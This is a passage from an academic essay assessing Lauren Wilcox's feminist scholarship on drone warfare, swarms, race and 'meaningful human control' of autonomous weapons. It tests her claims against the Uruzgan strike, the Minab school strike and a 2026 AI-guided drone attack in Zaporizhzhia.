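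This limits what Wilcox can conclude about causes. The transcript is good evidence of how the crew turned passengers into targets, but much weaker evidence of how far their talk determined the commander's decision. She asks what made the killing possible and acceptable, and the crew's language matters to that question even if better staff work would have prevented the strike. Military documents also cannot supply Afghans' own accounts. Jadaliyya's *Damage Control the Unbearable Whiteness of Drone Work* criticizes scholars of drone warfare for rarely treating Afghans as intellectual partners. The woman's memory of the prayer stop is a small example of what their accounts can add, because it changes the meaning of the crew's remark about the prayers and could not have been learned from the transcript.

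### The feelings of drone crews

Wilcox counts feelings among the things that make a target, and the Uruzgan record supports her. The Predator crew wanted to attack and said that one of the trucks "would make a beautiful target". The lead helicopter pilot knew the Special Forces team, believed they were about to be overrun and wanted to help them. Gregory suggests that distance can strengthen the wish to help, because remote crews are safe while the troops they watch are not. He adds that feelings varied. The commander who had cleared the attack went to the site and told investigators that he was "upset physically and emotionally".

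For *Grim reapers*, Lindsay Clark (2018) interviewed 15 former members of British Reaper crews for between one and three hours each. Nearly all said that saving lives was the best part of the job, and one fondly remembered keeping watch over soldiers as they slept. They were also proud of using weapons. A man whom Clark calls Dan, who had dropped five bombs that week, described meeting US fighter pilots who thought highly of themselves and asking how many they had dropped. Clark argues that killing and protecting both helped the crews claim the status of warriors, which other airmen doubted because the crews were in no physical danger.

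Clark's interviews complicate Wilcox's description in *Bodies of Violence* of the drone operator as a "post-gendered" figure. The crews cared a good deal about their standing in a masculine profession, whatever the job required of their bodies. Although Clark leaves the treatment of targets to Wilcox and others, her findings also suggest that a crew member who sees himself as the protector of soldiers on the ground has a motive to find a threat in an ambiguous image. The Uruzgan crew fit this description, but they were American, and Clark's interviewees were British volunteers looking back on their service. She found them through LinkedIn, and many were keen to "set the record straight". The interviews cannot show how often protectiveness leads to a wrongful strike.

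### Was the strike algorithmic?

Gregory finds "little sign of the harvesting of metadata or the mobilisation of algorithms" in Uruzgan. There was some talk, apparently based on radio chatter, of a Taliban leader in one of the vehicles, but nobody clearly linked the radios to the vehicles. He calls the attack "in effect, a signature strike" because the watchers decided that the vehicles' movements fitted a hostile pattern, but they found that pattern by eye. This is a serious problem for an article that uses the case to show what algorithms do with gender.

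A broader meaning of "algorithmic" offers a partial defence. Amoore and Raley use "algorithm" both for a technical process and as shorthand for the complex, opaque systems of people and machines around it. *Digitising the virtual* (2020), a *Millennium* article, similarly describes a drone assemblage that reads bodies and spaces as digitised data. On this view, the crew were already working algorithmically, because they converted people into a few standard values, such as adult or child, male or female, armed or unarmed, and passed the results to others to act on.

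Under the broader meaning of "algorithmic", which includes any routine sorting, Wilcox's description of the strike holds, but the strike gives less support to her conclusion. Uruzgan shows that people sort with prejudice, which few would deny, but not that software does. To show that software does too, she needs a further premise. Amoore and Raley supply one when they point out that an algorithm contains many past human decisions, including the choice of training data and how sensitive to make the algorithm. If people like the Uruzgan crew make those decisions, their categories can pass into the program. Prejudice could plausibly enter software this way, though the strike is not an example of it.

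Mike Hill takes a different view in *On Posthuman War* (2022). Italo Brandimarte (2023) explains in *Book Review* that Hill thinks military computation now goes beyond categories such as race and gender. The US census, for example, has multiplied ethnic categories and their combinations until identity looks fluid, and Hill argues that the state can then treat every citizen as a potential target. He also argues that data on physical terrain replace fixed identities in counterinsurgency, and that data on brain activity replace them in military neuroscience. Brandimarte contrasts Hill's view with Wilcox's article and doubts that race has lost its importance, citing scholars who trace the links between calculation and racial violence from the inventories of the slave trade to predictive policing.

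The lack of computation in the Uruzgan strike weakens Wilcox's claim about algorithms and makes the strike a poor test of Hill's, although the heavy reliance on a crude label for men appears to support Wilcox. A better test became possible soon after her article appeared, when the US Department of Defense announced Project Maven in April 2017. Lucy Suchman examines this programme, which was to apply machine learning to military data, including drone video, in *Algorithmic Warfare*. With access to the labels and errors of such a system, researchers could check whether it mistakes male civilians for fighters more often than female ones, and whether local dress makes the errors worse.

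## Swarms, zombies and autonomous weapons

In her second book project, *War Beyond the Human*, Wilcox moves from drones to swarms and zombies. She has been working on it since at least 2017, and it does not appear to have been published. The University of Cambridge website still describes her as "currently working on" it, but the publication list on the same page stops at 2017, so the page may be well out of date. The best guides to the book's argument are the outline she wrote for her fellowship at CRASSH and her articles on the swarm and the zombie.

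In the outline, Wilcox asks what happens to the gender of violence when war no longer depends on whole, individual bodies. Theorists of war have usually tied gender to the people who fight and the people they protect. But a force made up of code, sensors and prostheses as well as people has no single sex from which to infer its gender. Wilcox still looks for gender in this kind of war, in three "figurations": the drone, the swarm and the zombie.

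A figuration is an image that also shapes practice. Engineers who picture a beehive may build aircraft that take cues from one another, as bees do, and an officer who pictures insurgents as a hive may look for a nest to destroy. Wilcox suggests that the drone troubles people partly because it does not fit the gendered categories of IR theory, and partly because it revives an old fear that man's creations, imagined as feminine, will escape his control.

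The last chapter of the plan returns to the body politic, Hobbes's picture of the state as a body. People often define war and torture by their effects on bodies, so Wilcox thinks a changed understanding of bodies calls for a new vocabulary of political violence.

### The swarm

In *Drones, Swarms, and Becoming-Insect*, a 2017 article for *Feminist Review*, Wilcox expects armies to turn to swarms, which solve problems without central organisation. Swarms differ from the mechanical soldier that people who worry about killer robots often picture, one stronger and calmer than the man it replaces. Each drone in a swarm might follow fairly simple rules, such as keeping its distance from its neighbours and passing on what it detects. The group could then search a valley without any single drone holding the plan, and could continue after losing several drones.

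Feminist critics of war can attack the robot soldier, an idealised man in metal, with familiar arguments about armies and masculinity. Those arguments apply less well to a swarm, which has no hero and no individual body. Wilcox therefore wants a "more troubled and troubling" account of gender in war than a general critique of masculinism can give. She also sees an opportunity, because a fighting force that is not made up of individual men might let people rewrite the opposition between masculine and feminine.

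The terrorist enemy also appears as a swarm, and Wilcox warns that insect metaphors will become "technologies of racialisation", or ways of marking people as a lesser race. The danger is clear when the metaphor describes an enemy, because it makes killing sound like pest control and leaves nobody to negotiate with. It is less clear how an air force racialises anyone by comparing its own drones to bees, since that comparison is a compliment. One possible answer is that the two images work as a pair, so that acting without a leader seems ingenious in the drones but menacing in the enemy.

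Following the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, Wilcox treats the insect as more than a metaphor. From Hayles she takes a "double vision", which means attention to both the power of a simulation and the material things that produce it. For drone swarms, this means asking how the image of the hive affects military thinking and what the machines are and do.

Wilcox takes both threatening and hopeful examples from fiction in the swarm article. She had written about science fiction before, in a 2013 chapter for a volume on IR and *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series about machines that pass for human. The threatening examples include the Borg of *Star Trek*, a collective of cyborgs that absorbs other species into one mind, and the film *The Fly*, in which a scientist merges with an insect. The hopeful examples are two stories about societies without men. In Charlotte Perkins Gilman's *Herland*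 (1915), three male explorers find a peaceful country of women who conceive on their own. In *Houston, Houston, Do You Read?* (1976), by James Tiptree Jr., three astronauts reach a future Earth where the men have died out and women reproduce by cloning. Wilcox finds in such stories a "becoming-insect" that could be a feminist utopia.

*Herland* is an awkward source of support for an article about race. Gilman's narrator takes the women to be of "Aryan stock". Their country is harmonious partly because they have already decided who belongs in it, and they discourage those they consider unfit from having children.

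### The zombie

Zombies were already a teaching device in IR before Wilcox wrote about them. In *Theories of International Politics and Zombies* (2011), the political scientist Daniel Drezner asked how each school of IR would expect governments to respond to an outbreak. The book's humor depends on everyone agreeing that the zombies are no longer people. Wilcox is interested in how anyone comes to be regarded that way. With Stefanie Fishel she wrote "Politics of the Living Dead: Race and Exceptionalism in the Apocalypse" (2017) for a special issue of the journal *Millennium* on race in IR.

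The zombie has a racial history rooted in plantation slavery. It came into American popular culture from Haiti, where it was a dead person whom a sorcerer had put to work. Later films made zombies a mindless crowd that survivors may shoot without guilt. In the CRASSH outline, Wilcox uses the figure to move from the biopolitics of keeping people alive to a necropolitics of "life-in-death and death-in-life". She has in mind not only the myth but also real people who are "not human but also not not-human". Considering zombies alongside swarms raises the question of whom others may kill without feeling that they have killed a person, as well as who or what does the fighting.

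### The objection from Black studies

Scholars in Black studies object that posthuman theorists question the boundary between humans and machines or animals but neglect how race shaped the idea of the human. In *Humanist Missteps, A Black Studies Critique of Posthumanist Archaeologies*, Greer (2024) makes this argument against archaeologists who have adopted posthuman theory. He does not discuss Wilcox, but the argument also applies to her field.

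It relies on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter's history of the idea of the human. Wynter argues that before Europeans began to colonise other continents, they ranked people by faith, and a person could rise by converting. Colonisers then met people who had never had the chance to reject Christianity, so they needed another reason to subjugate them. They ranked peoples by supposed rationality, with Europeans at the top and sub-Saharan Africans at the bottom. In the nineteenth century the test became economic success, which white men could achieve far more easily than others. At each stage, Europeans defined the full human only by contrast with people they judged to fall short. Bruno Latour, a leading source for posthumanists, traces the idea to seventeenth-century European science and treats it as separate from colonial conquest. A theorist who follows Latour can reject the division between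 people and things without challenging the ranking of people.

Wilcox acknowledges the problem in her outline, where she notes that critical race theorists and feminists have criticised theories of the posthuman for reproducing ideas of the human that depend on race and gender. The zombie seems to be her main response. Her phrase "not not-human" is close to a point that Greer takes from Zakiyyah Jackson, that racism treats its victims as inferior humans more often than as non-humans. Still, Wilcox draws many of her central concepts from Haraway, Hayles and Braidotti, who belong to the posthuman tradition, and a chapter on race does not by itself change those concepts. Greer's view does not rule out her approach, since he thinks the two critiques complement each other.

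### Who is the human in the loop?

Wilcox wrote the chapter "No Humans in the Loop: Killer Robots, Race and AI" for *Feminist AI* (2023), a book that came out of a 2020–2022 collaboration between her Centre and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The chapter appears to be her latest publication on military technology. Reviewers of the 21-chapter book have given hers only a phrase or so. Johnson (2025), reviewing the book in *Tecnoscienza*, gives the chapter's subject as "what we mean by human". Harrison, in another review, groups it with work that uses military history to explain why technology seems masculine.

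A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve a machine's action before it happens. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many critics of these weapons want to put a human back in the loop. Wilcox earlier objected to liberalism's treatment of the white, propertied man as the standard human, which suggests why she would ask which human they mean. If that standard survives, "human" readily covers the officer who approves a strike but may not cover the people on the ground.

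This would mean that a human in the loop cannot guarantee humane treatment. People were involved at every stage of the Uruzgan strike, and several of them helped misidentify families as fighters. Aradau and Bunz (2022) make the related argument that drawing a clear line between humans and machines in public debate on AI hides the distinctions people draw between what Wynter calls "this or that genre of being human".

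### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often ask for "meaningful human control", which is usually taken to require a person with enough information, time and authority to refuse. In its chapter on Gaza, *Militarising Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing from the feminist foreign policy group CFFP, contrasts this standard with merely keeping a human in the loop. According to Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026), Israeli forces in Gaza used a system called Lavender that reportedly listed some 37,000 people as potential targets. Approving targets from a list that long can easily become a formality.

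Other scholars have raised Wilcox's question about the people in control. Kanetake (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses liberal, critical race and postmodern feminism to reconsider which "humans" help control such weapons and which are absent. A liberal feminist might count the women among the negotiators and engineers, while a critical race feminist would also ask whether the people most likely to be targeted have any say. Kanetake concludes that feminist criticism has yet to reach the international negotiations. Williams (2021), in *Locating LAWS*, argues that the scholarship is similarly narrow, relying on a Western and modernist view of knowledge.

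Suchman told a UN meeting in 2016 that autonomous weapons could not comply with the laws of war. In *Il/legal War* (2025), she argues that meaningful human control should extend beyond the weapon to include democratic control over whether to start wars "in our names". A rule about targeting would not provide this, because an army could closely supervise every strike in a war its public never agreed to.

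The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) goes further and wants states to ban all military use of AI. Acheson (2025), in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, says that software amplifies its makers' gender and racial bias and that governance is too weak to restrain the companies that profit. Acheson also defends human judgement because soldiers, unlike machines, may feel compassion or refuse an order. Wilcox's work complicates this last argument. In Uruzgan, sympathy for American soldiers made some of the crews readier to attack, though staff at Kandahar had doubts of the kind Acheson wants to preserve.

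A critique of the word "human" can make it easy to forget two practical strengths of the demand for human control. The demand assigns responsibility. As Acheson puts it, "We cannot lock up a machine for committing war crimes". Diplomats can also write it into law. A treaty can require a commander to verify a target and be able to call off an attack, though it could hardly require the commander to see everyone on the screen as fully human. According to Moffett, over 70 states said in early September 2026 that they were ready to move forward with negotiations on a treaty against killer robots.

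A strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 supports both sides. It killed more than 156 people, most of them children, at the start of the US-Israeli attack on Iran. A US inquiry found that targeting data still showed the school as part of a neighbouring military compound, years after the two had separated. Human involvement did not prevent the deaths, but a UN fact-finding mission could call the strike a likely war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to check the target, a duty that falls on people.

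Campaigners for control have also considered race. Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition against these weapons, calls weapons "tools of colonial and imperial power" and wants a "race-sensitive" approach to autonomous ones. Wilcox's criticism therefore applies best to arguments that a human presence is enough. It explains why a good rule might fail in practice without offering a better one.

### A test case in Zaporizhzhia

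On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing two men and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Operators had programmed it to fly to the station, where it selected its own target, most likely propane tanks, according to Kramer's (2026) *New York Times* article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. In wreckage from this and other attacks in the city, Ukrainian investigators found commercial Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas. Unencrypted code showed which objects the drones had been trained to recognise.

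Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Moffett makes the broader claim that it is the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians anywhere. The evidence in the *Times* better supports Bondar's claim.

Wilcox published her work on the subject before the attack, so this application of her ideas is not her own. Her view that people still decide, even when machines do much of the work, holds up well. The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, fits only the final choice of target. People had chosen the petrol station, trained the drone to attack propane tanks and launched it at a city. Moffett thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime, so there are people to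 hold responsible even though nobody was steering the drone.

Her argument about gender and race fits this case less well. The software seems to have been looking for tanks, and nothing reported suggests that it sorted people into men and women or fighters and civilians. The victims died because it did not have to recognise them. Exposing people to death in this way still counts as necropolitics, but the passengers in Uruzgan became targets because of how they were classified. The case also only partly supports her forecast of swarms. The drone was small and cheap and looked nothing like a robot soldier, but the *Times* report gives no sign that it coordinated with others.

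Some experts draw the opposite lesson from such weapons and say that future munitions should be required to carry AI, because an ordinary shell cannot detect what it will hit. That argument depends on what the software can recognise, since a drone that can recognise propane tanks but not people is little safer for a passer-by than a shell. A pilot watching the video might have noticed three people running for shelter and turned the drone away. But human control would not have guaranteed their safety. Russian airstrikes have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians, nearly all in attacks where people chose the targets.
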